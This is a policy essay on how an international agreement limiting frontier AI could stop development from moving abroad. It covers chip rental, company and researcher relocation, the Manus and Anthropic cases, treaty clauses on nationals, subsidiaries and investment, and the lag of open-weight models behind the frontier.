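Renting chips is more like reflagging, since a developer can switch to a data centre in another country by signing a contract. But large clusters of unused chips are far scarcer than registries willing to sell a flag. When ICCAT's members refused tuna from named flag states, fishing vessels moved to other flags. If members of an AI agreement refused to supply chips to named host states, developers would probably move to other hosts too, but more slowly.

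Under pressure, some of the tankers left weak registries for Russia, which could protect them. If small host states turned AI developers away, the developers might likewise move to a powerful non-member that wants advanced AI for its own reasons, and members would have much less influence there.

Port controls have no close equivalent for finished models, because a developer can send a model's weights over the internet, while fish have to be brought ashore. Members could require documents for any model sold in their markets, showing who trained it, where and with how much compute. If a few large markets provide most of a developer's revenue, this requirement could be as effective against sellers as the toothfish scheme was. But like the EU's rules on sales, it would miss models that nobody sells. That gap matters less in fishing, because a company that cannot sell its catch has little reason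 to fish.

Documentation would suit chips better than models because so few factories make chips, and Belfield's proposed chip registry would work similarly. The toothfish scheme suggests that the registry should cover advanced chips wherever they are made, so that nobody can pass off restricted chips as exempt ones, and that non-member states should be able to join on equal terms. Inspectors would also need independent evidence to check the documents against, such as a data centre's power use, which would serve the same purpose as satellite tracking of fishing vessels.

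An AI agreement would also need to stop a larger share of outside activity than a fishing agreement does. A fish stock can recover if poachers take 90% fewer fish, but a single frontier training run outside an AI agreement could replace most of the capability that members had given up.

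## Whether AI companies and researchers could relocate

An AI company could reincorporate abroad, much as a shipowner changes flags, or it could move more of its business there. How much power the home state keeps depends on which of four kinds of move the company makes.

If a company changes only its place of incorporation, its staff, chips and bank accounts stay within the home state's reach, and some laws apply regardless of the change. The November 2026 US rule on rented chips depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. US tax law still treats a company as American if it reincorporates abroad and its old shareholders keep at least 80% of it.

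Moving the headquarters takes the managers and core staff abroad, and often the ownership of the code and models.

A company that opens a laboratory abroad is still based in its home country. According to Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic*, Anthropic had about 200 employees in the UK in spring 2026, 60 of them researchers, and OpenAI planned to make London its largest research centre outside the United States. If the home country were a member state, it could order the parent company to stop such a laboratory's work, but a local company could then hire the trained team.

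Finally, researchers can leave one by one, with only what they remember.

### Why a frontier company probably could not leave the United States

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the US president could stop a frontier company from leaving and probably would. The claim is about companies that want to escape the US government's power completely. Such a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because renting from an American cloud company would leave it exposed to that power.

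Chips are the easiest part of a relocation to block. Shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the company sells nothing, and the president can tighten export rules without asking Congress. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier company would need to move millions out of data centres that the government can easily watch.

The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict transfers of money and intellectual property. It allows him to freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners if he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company could hardly relocate without such transactions. Banks, cloud companies and shipping firms that helped would risk prosecution, and foreign banks that do business in the United States would probably refuse to help.

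A company could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but it would have to find new investors and a supply of chips that the United States could not cut off. If it secretly took its models along, a highly capable system would appear abroad without any visible training run, which would look suspicious.

The legal part of this argument is stronger than the political part, which is a forecast. Redwood Research expects the government to block a move even to an allied country, and compares the likely shock to that of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin leaving for Canada.

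The nearest thing to a test of whether an AI company could relocate is Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration. In March 2026 the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models without restrictions. The mayor of London then invited it to expand there, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*, and British officials prepared to offer a larger office and a dual stock market listing. Austrian politicians wanted the EU to offer it a "new home", as Knudsen reported in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (2026). Anthropic did expand in London but kept its headquarters in San Francisco. *US AI giants are flocking to London* (Constantin, 2026) describes American AI companies taking record amounts of office space in the city. Anthropic may never have wanted to leave the US, so the case is weak evidence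 about whether it could have.

### Objections to the argument

Readers of the essay pointed out that the same government lets Nvidia sell chips to China and supports new data centres in the Gulf. Both earn money for American companies, while a company's departure would mainly cost the country money, so the government could easily allow them and still forbid a departure. The objection is stronger if the move is gradual. A company could place each new data centre abroad with official approval until most of its computing power was there. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but the government has since withdrawn it.

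Another objection was that no export control covered model weights. The government had dropped the only rule written for them, but in June 2026 it showed that it could restrict a model by letter in an afternoon. It is less clear whether courts would uphold such restrictions. The emergency powers act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied on that exemption to block orders against TikTok.

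A company could also move to Europe and keep renting American data centres, but it would still be subject to American pressure. If the United States had joined an agreement, the training would also still happen on a member's territory.

The most serious difficulty is that keeping existing AI chips in the country may soon matter much less than controlling where new ones go. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6 times a year, today's chips will make up only about 15% of it in two years. Controlling where new chips go depends on manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea.

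Few destinations have enough money, electricity and independence from the US government. According to Crunchbase figures quoted in the discussion, venture investment in 2025 was $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

All of this assumes that the home government wants to keep its companies. If the United States joined an agreement, it would have an extra reason to stop them from leaving, since they would be going abroad to do work it had just restricted. If it stayed out, members could not rely on this argument, because their companies could move to the United States, where most of the chips and investors already are. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent could offer the researchers jobs in California.

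### Manus

China has already tried to control a company after it moved abroad. Butterfly Effect, a Beijing start-up, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking a trip or sorting job applications from a single instruction. Soon afterwards Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investor, led a $75 million funding round. Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices, moved its core team to Singapore and reincorporated its parent company there, which helped it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

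Chinese regulators began a review in January. In March they summoned two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them and told them not to leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Manus still had affiliates registered in China. On 27 April the government ordered the parties to undo the completed purchase.

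After China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus, Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other earlier shareholders bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), and on 1 September Manus became independent again under its founders. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante* calls this the first time anyone has dismantled a completed deal in the AI industry. Someone familiar with the government's thinking had wrongly told the Financial Times that the order was mostly a warning, because "it's hard to unwind a done deal", as The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reported.

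China reversed Meta's acquisition of Manus, which had moved to Singapore. Hoje Macau's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) reported that Manus still operates there, that Tencent has only a minority stake, and that China planned to let the founders travel again. Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its products by April, and Meta's engineers will remember what they learned. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reported that Manus has since started hiring a team to develop products for China.

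The case shows that a home state can still put pressure on a company through its founders, affiliates and buyers. But the founders went to Beijing when officials summoned them, and Meta, which sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies, had reasons to comply. Singapore said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, Caixin reported. A host that wanted the company for strategic reasons might have protected it. Manus also built its agent on other developers' models, so nobody yet knows how a host would treat a company that trains frontier models.

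China then turned its response into general rules. Since 1 July 2026, investors may not send technical staff abroad or train people there as a way of transferring technology that is barred from export, and the government can undo completed foreign deals. Reuters' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) describes this as a ban on moving talent in sensitive sectors without approval. The passage it quotes is narrower, since it forbids using people to transfer banned technology but doesn't forbid them to change jobs.

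A draft export list of 16 October would also restrict transfers of large models' core technology. The restriction would cover models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten most capable, according to the Chinese magazine 南风窗. Handing control of a company to foreign owners could count as a transfer, but selling access over the internet would not. Technology that developers had already published would be exempt.

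### The American restriction of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

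American law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. But this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. It treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to its earlier guidance on cloud services. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. By 1 July it had lifted the controls on both models without explaining them, as Zafar reported in *Anthropic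 Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

The order shows how quickly a government can separate foreign researchers from a company's best models. Losing access might limit what they learn in future, but it also gives them a reason to take what they already know elsewhere. Anthropic warned investors in October that the government might take "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the company had 219 approved workers on H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign staff, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Not all of them do research, and the figure excludes foreigners with other visas.

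### How many researchers could lead a frontier run

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who could lead a frontier training run, but the number is probably in the hundreds. Author lists give a rough idea of team sizes. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. If we guess that a dozen leading developers each have 20 to 50 people who make the main technical decisions, the total is between 240 and 600.

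The best data on where AI researchers work cover a wider group than the staff of frontier companies. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those it ranked in the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States, 12% in China and 8% in the UK. An agreement between those three countries would have covered about three-quarters of them. The figures are old, and conference data may miss staff at frontier companies, which now publish much less of their work.

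Researchers also seem to be moving less. Among MacroPolo's top 20% of AI researchers, the share working outside the country where they took their first degree fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. The share working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 DeepSeek authors and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. China could therefore build a strong team without attracting many people from abroad, but a small Gulf state would have to recruit them.

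### What a few leavers could take with them

People who have run large training projects know which methods work and which expensive experiments failed, and much of this knowledge never appears in papers. Small groups have used it to catch up quickly. Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and the company had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 and released a competitive small model within months.

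A more worrying example is Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer at the chipmaker TSMC who moved to Samsung and then, in 2017, to SMIC. Many people in the industry credit him with speeding up both companies' progress. But both already had factories and thousands of engineers, and SMIC is still behind TSMC. Despite its founders' experience, Mistral has not caught up with the largest American developers, which have far more chips.

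How much relocating researchers could help a developer depends on its equipment. If a few researchers who relocate know enough to make training three times as efficient, a developer with 1,000 H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, could get the equivalent of about 9 × 10^24. That is still only about a hundredth of a 10^27 FLOP run. With 100,000 H100s, the same help would let the developer nearly match that run. Members should therefore worry most about researchers who go to states that already have large data centres.

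Researchers who left would also lack their former employer's code, data and test results, unless they stole them. Redwood Research accepts that individuals can leave with their own money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with American companies. That is probably right while those companies keep improving, because the researchers' knowledge would soon go out of date. If an agreement stopped frontier work in member states, companies there would no longer be advancing, so the knowledge would stay useful for longer. More researchers would also want to leave, because the agreement would have ended the work they were trained to do.

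### The right to leave a country

Human rights law would limit a government's power to keep its researchers at home. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this right by law where necessary for reasons such as national security. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it.

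The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Bartik v. Russia* in 2006. Russia had refused a passport to a man who had once worked on rockets and wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The court reasoned that he could have passed on secrets without going abroad, so the ban did little to protect them. An AI researcher could likewise advise a foreign developer by video call.

American courts allow some restrictions on travel abroad. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. That decision concerned what Agee was doing, and gives little support for preventing people from leaving because of their expertise.

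China now requires AI specialists at private companies to get approval before they travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. Semafor's *China tightens rules on outbound investment* mentions reported limits on staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek. Such rules might keep some specialists in China, but could also persuade others to leave early or never return.

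States can restrict the work researchers do abroad rather than their travel. A Taiwanese court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015 without confining him to Taiwan, and a treaty could require members to forbid their nationals from joining banned projects abroad. Members could not rely on employers to impose such restrictions by contract, because California, where many frontier researchers work, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

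Governments could also pay researchers to stay. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that gave weapons scientists grants for civilian work. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea, but those with Western grants were less willing to go. The survey measured intentions, and scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways.

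Paying 600 AI researchers $1 million each for a year would cost about as much as buying 19,000 H100s. A wealthy non-member could still outbid the members for the few people it wanted most, since Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million.

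## Treaty clauses covering nationals, subsidiaries and capital abroad

A member state that bans a training run at home can also forbid its citizens, companies and investors to take part in the same run abroad. An anti-circumvention clause in a treaty requires members to do this. The clause works through people, companies and money that members already govern, and puts no duty on the non-member state where the chips are. The amount of leakage it prevents therefore depends largely on how the drafters define the people, companies and money it covers.

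### Nationals

In the 1980s the West German company Imhausen-Chemie secretly helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, partly through a company in Hong Kong. Germany responded in 1990 by making it a crime for Germans to help with such weapons anywhere in the world. Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention introduced a similar rule for all members, requiring each to extend its criminal law to banned activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

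The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to apply its criminal law to what its nationals do anywhere in the world, but only if they are natural persons, meaning human beings. It covers companies only for what they do on a member's territory or in other places under its jurisdiction. If an American company made nerve gas in a non-member state, the treaty would require the United States to be able to prosecute the American managers, but not the company. An AI developer could get around a similar clause by putting nationals of non-member states in charge of a training run abroad.

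The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) requires its parties to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, "directly or through intermediaries", and to be able to punish companies for it. Parties must also claim jurisdiction if any part of the offence took place on their territory. Similar wording in an AI treaty would cover a manager who approved a foreign training run from a head office in a member state.

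The convention is weaker on bribes that nationals pay entirely abroad. A member has to prosecute these only if it already "has jurisdiction to prosecute its nationals for offences committed abroad", so the convention requires less of a country whose criminal law rarely applies outside its borders. But a member that refuses to extradite someone solely because they are its national must refer the case to its own prosecutors.

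European fishing rules also apply to the owners behind a foreign company. Since 2010 the European Union has forbidden its nationals to support or engage in illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing under any flag, including as "operators or beneficial owners". A beneficial owner profits from a ship that someone else owns on paper. EU nationals may not sell ships to the operators of blacklisted vessels, and governments may not give those operators public aid.

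In 2002 Spain introduced penalties for Spaniards who worked on ships under flags of convenience, and in 2014 it widened its fisheries law. In 2016 it fined companies and people linked to Vidal Armadores, a Galician firm, about €17.8 million over toothfish poaching. A criminal case against the same network failed that December, when Spain's Supreme Court held that Spanish courts had no jurisdiction over fishing from foreign ships on the high seas. The fisheries law expressly covered Spaniards on such ships, but the general criminal code did not. An AI treaty should therefore require members to expressly cover training abroad in their laws rather than rely on existing offences.

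### Assistance, technology and public finance

Someone can make a banned training run possible without taking part in it, for example by lending money, supplying equipment or teaching the staff. Weapons treaties prohibit such assistance. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. "Anyone" includes non-member states and their companies.

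The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a narrower ban on assistance: nuclear-weapon states promise not to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make a bomb, which leaves them free to help each other. An AI treaty that copied this wording might stop members from helping a newcomer but not from helping a non-member that already had frontier developers.

Governments disagree about how indirect assistance can be and still be banned. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans assistance in almost the same words as the chemical treaty, and about a dozen countries have passed laws banning investment in manufacturers of these bombs. Britain took a narrower view in 2009. It considered it illegal to fund production of the bombs, but not to make a general loan to a company that also made other things. Under the British reading, an AI treaty would not cover most financing, because developers usually raise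 money for the whole company rather than for a particular training run.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 4 bars member governments from providing new "subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance programmes" for exports of equipment, plants or technology that would help a non-member produce these chemicals, but private banks may still lend for such exports. Governments only have to "discourage" exports of the technology itself, as far as practicable.

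Article 4 also restricts trade in the chemicals and in products that contain them. Members considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing any, such as electronics cleaned with an ozone-damaging solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers would have the same difficulty with a drug or computer chip designed with a banned AI model.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol has two exceptions that would suit an AI treaty. Members may export technology to non-members for recovering, destroying or replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and a non-member that proves it is following the rules can trade as if it had joined. Every country eventually did join. Fear of losing trade was probably one reason, but richer members also paid poorer members' compliance costs. Manufacturers also soon found substitutes for the chemicals, whereas AI developers have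 no obvious substitute for a frontier model.

### Private investment

The United States has the most detailed rules on private investment abroad. Since January 2025, Treasury Department regulations have restricted certain investments by "US persons" in China-linked companies that work on semiconductors, AI systems or quantum technology. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone in the United States.

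The AI rules depend partly on training compute. A US person may not invest in a Chinese-linked company that is developing a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if most of the training data are biological sequences. For models below these limits but above 10^23 FLOP, the investor must notify the Treasury. Stricter rules apply to models for uses such as weapons and mass surveillance. Investing in the developer of an ordinary model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would require only a notification, although MIRI's draft would ban the model itself.

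An American parent company must take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making investments that the parent is forbidden to make. Control usually means holding more than half of the votes. An American manager at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct such an investment, but may recuse themselves and let colleagues decide.

The regulations leave many kinds of financing uncovered. Americans can buy publicly traded shares, including those of Alibaba, which trains its own large models. Ordinary bank loans are generally exempt, as are passive stakes of up to $2 million in investment funds. A customer can also pay a developer years in advance, which finances chips about as well as an investment does. Moving to another country can also help a company avoid the regulations, as it did for Manus when it moved from Beijing to Singapore.

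Congress strengthened the programme with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which became law on 18 December 2025. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that the act gives express congressional authority to a programme that had previously rested on an executive order.

The act will cover more technologies and extend the restrictions to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro government lasts, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* notes that the Treasury has 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to issue the regulations needed for these changes, and that the existing rules apply until then.

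The budget suggests that the government intends to enforce the programme. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) reports that the act authorises $150 million for the Treasury in each of the next two fiscal years. By comparison, the committee that screens foreign investment into the United States had about $45 million in fiscal year 2025.

Even the expanded programme would do little to enforce an AI agreement, because it covers only a short list of rival states. An American fund could still pay for a frontier training run in the Gulf or Norway. A treaty would have to cover investment in every non-member state, including friendly ones.

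### Which foreign companies a treaty would cover

A rule for members' companies has to define which companies those are. Governments use four main tests:

- Place of incorporation: a member state's law created the company.
- 50% ownership: a member state's company or nationals own more than half of it.
- Effective control: a member state's company or nationals can decide what it does, whatever their share.
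- Ultimate parent: the company at the top of the ownership chain has its headquarters in a member state.

Take an imaginary group of companies:

- **Elm**, a holding company incorporated and based in a non-member state, with thousands of small shareholders around the world
  - **Alder**, a developer incorporated in a member state (Elm owns 100%)
    - **Birch**, incorporated in a non-member state (Alder owns 100%)
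    - **Cedar**, incorporated in a non-member state (Alder owns 40% and appoints most of the directors)
  - **Dogwood**, incorporated in a non-member state (Elm owns 100%)

| Covered by the test? | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Yes | No | No | No |
| 50% ownership | No | Yes | No | No |
| Effective control | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ultimate parent | No | No | No | No |

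The incorporation test does not cover Birch, even though Alder owns all of it. Alder could avoid the test by setting up a subsidiary in an afternoon.

An ownership test of 50% covers Birch but misses Cedar, where Alder owns a smaller share but still makes the decisions. Owners adjust their holdings to such thresholds. The Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake in the energy and metals group En+ from about 70% to just under 45% to get American sanctions on the group lifted. The Treasury also limited him to 35% of the votes rather than rely on the smaller stake alone.

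A test of effective control covers Cedar, but regulators have to find out who really makes its decisions. American sanctions on Iran offer a usable definition of control. They apply to a foreign company if an American one holds at least half of its shares, holds a majority of its board seats or otherwise controls its "actions, policies, or personnel decisions". If the subsidiary breaks the rules, the American parent pays the penalty.

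The ultimate-parent test, which the United States uses in its rule on rented chips, covers none of the group because Elm is based in a non-member state. If Elm moved its headquarters to a member state, the test would cover Alder, Birch and Dogwood, and probably Cedar. The test works well against long chains of subsidiaries, but it depends entirely on where the top company is based.

A treaty could cover any company that meets at least one of the four tests. In this example, that would include every company except Elm and Dogwood. Dogwood is the more worrying of the two, since Elm could move Alder's code and research team there. Members would then need the duty not to assist, which would forbid Alder from handing over the code, and the rule on nationals, which would apply to the researchers.

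### How governments have enforced the Anti-Bribery Convention

Members of the Anti-Bribery Convention had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings by the end of 2024, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had also imposed 201 administrative and civil sanctions. But 16 of the 46 members had never reported any sanction. New criminal sanctions on individuals have fallen from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to about 22.

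Better laws can still lead to little enforcement. Belgium extended its time limit for bribery cases, broadened companies' liability and made it easier to prosecute corruption abroad. Yet between its 2013 OECD review and the next one, it convicted five people and sanctioned no companies, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD*.

The largest foreign bribery cases have depended heavily on the United States. An OECD study of 31 cases that several governments resolved together between 2008 and March 2026 found that the United States took part in all of them and accounted for about 58% of the individual settlements and judgments (anticor.world, 2026). In February 2025 President Trump paused new American investigations into foreign bribery, and the Justice Department resumed them that June under narrower guidelines. A treaty that relies on one main enforcer can weaken quickly when that country's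 policy changes.

Governments have a reason not to prosecute their own companies for bribery abroad, because a prosecution hurts one of their exporters and mostly benefits people elsewhere. Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention was meant to prevent this by forbidding members to let "national economic interest" or relations with another state influence a case. Britain nevertheless ended an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2006, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence. The government cited national security, and the country's highest court upheld the decision in 2008.

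Governments would have far fewer companies to monitor under an AI agreement than under an anti-bribery treaty, and a large data centre is harder to hide than a bribe. But they could often invoke national security, since many of them see frontier AI as a military advantage. A single refusal to prosecute could also matter far more, because there are so few frontier developers.

### What MIRI's draft would and would not cover

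MIRI's draft treaty is strictest about hardware. Members would normally refuse to send AI chips or chipmaking equipment to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". The rule covers foreign subsidiaries of members' companies, so an American cloud company could not normally ship new chips to its data centre in a non-member state. Even ordinary advanced chips would need authorisation.

Developers in non-member states could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor what they did. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban these rentals too. The draft has no matching clause for developers from member states that rent chips in non-member states.

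Whether that developer would break the treaty depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction". A member may not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the limit. A government could read the phrase to include its nationals and companies abroad, or to cover only its territory, much as the European Court of Human Rights has treated jurisdiction as mainly territorial. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this doubt for individuals by mentioning nationality explicitly. A subsidiary incorporated in a non-member state, such as Birch, would probably fall outside MIRI's wording on either reading.

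The rules on research are broader. Members must not assist prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or supplying tools and chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. They want each of the three states to be responsible for stopping its part.

However, this list covers research, not training runs as such. Suppose an investor in a member state pays for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a non-member state, and the developer uses only published methods. The run is a hundred times over the limit but may involve no prohibited research. The general promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) might cover the investor, though a court would hesitate to punish someone under such vague wording. The draft has no express rule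 on private investment in foreign training.

The draft also only partly covers researchers who move abroad. Each member would have an agency that penalises "domestic researchers" for restricted work, but that term does not clearly include citizens who have emigrated. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so tracking many of them may be feasible. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers, which could encourage staff at foreign projects to report those projects.

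The draft's measures against non-members start with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and include sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort. Much of its protection against leakage therefore depends on threats to the host state. The milder option of punishing members' own investors and companies is less developed.

Members could also leave if they gave 12 months' notice and removed their chip clusters or made them unusable. These conditions would stop a country from joining to obtain chips and then quitting. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time and members should be able to respond if a non-member catches up. A shorter period would also make it easier for a government to free its companies from the rules on foreign training.

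### Objections and replies

Host states may complain that members are regulating business outside their own territory. Usually a company can obey both governments, because the host allows the training but does not require it. The two conflict when a court in the host state orders a subsidiary to fulfil a contract, as a Dutch court did with Sensor. A treaty could excuse a parent company that had tried to prevent the training run and reported the order at once. If the excuse were wider, companies could ask friendly host governments to issue such orders.

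Some governments go further and pass blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU has one against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and China introduced similar rules in 2021. The European law has had limited effect. The French energy company Total left a large Iranian gas project in 2018 because it could not risk losing access to American banks and investors. In 2021 the EU's highest court told judges to consider a company's likely losses before making it continue a contract with an Iranian customer. Members of an AI agreement could promise not to use blocking statutes against each other. They would have to rely on their markets and chips being worth more to a company than its business in a non-member state that has such a statute.

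Dual nationals raise a question of fairness. A researcher with American and Emirati passports might have lived in Abu Dhabi since childhood and have no other connection to the United States. International law generally allows each country to treat such a person as its own national. The treaty could limit the offence to people who knew that the training run was forbidden. It could also let members give priority to the country where the person lives, but this would exempt people living in non-member states. A safer rule would keep the ban on frontier work but not penalize dual nationals for ordinary jobs at the same company. Members should also apply the ban to their long-term foreign residents, or a developer could send them abroad in place of citizens.

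A more basic objection is that, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. Clauses on nationals, exports and investment are consistent with that rule because they impose duties on members. MIRI's provisions on sabotage and military strikes are much harder to defend. Members can agree not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but a non-member target keeps its rights under the UN Charter. The charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would not accept that a training run qualifies.

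A state can also accept duties without joining an agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would matter a great deal because the chipmaker TSMC is based in Taiwan.

### What a workable AI clause would need

A clause that covered the arrangements above would probably need these elements:

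- A ban on ordering, directing, staffing, financing or supplying a training run above the limit, wherever the chips are. This should apply to training as well as research.
- A list of the people and companies covered: nationals, long-term residents, and companies that meet any of the four tests. Parent companies should be liable for subsidiaries they control.
- A rule that a company stays covered for several years if it moves its headquarters or sells part of a subsidiary after negotiations begin. Otherwise the talks themselves would give companies time to reorganise.
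- A broad definition of finance that includes loans, computing credits and large advance payments. Small passive investments could be exempt. Investors should be able to get a confidential answer before a deal, as the COINS Act requires, according to Latham & Watkins.
- Permission to help non-members with safety testing, security and monitoring. A blanket ban on assistance could prevent a researcher from fixing a dangerous fault in a foreign model.
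- Equal treatment for non-members that accept inspections and follow the limits, as under the Montreal Protocol.
- A duty to investigate credible reports and publish the results, with a right for other members to prosecute if the home state does nothing. A government that drops a case on security grounds should have to explain itself to the other members in confidence.
- A condition for taking effect that includes the states with the most influence. The Anti-Bribery Convention needed five of the ten largest exporters, with at least 60% of those countries' combined exports. A simple 60% share of computing power would not work for AI, since the United States could meet it alone. The condition should also require the main chip suppliers and several of the states that host large data centres.

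## Models and methods that spread without relocation

Clauses on nationals, subsidiaries and investors do not stop a developer in a non-member state from downloading a model or reading a research paper. The developer can benefit from members' work even if no chips, researchers or money leave the member states. It can start from an open-weight model, copy published methods, train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, or use stolen weights.

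### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a large training run without needing the chips for one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. An Epoch AI comparison from October 2025 had put the lag at three months.

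The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer tests of this second kind and gives them less weight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months by October on a different set of cyber tests, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

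A four-month lag may understate how far behind these developers would be on their own, because they had a stronger model to imitate and may have tuned their own models for well-known tests. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that training on other models' outputs may explain the gap. The lag also counts from the release of a closed model, which the company may have been using internally for months.

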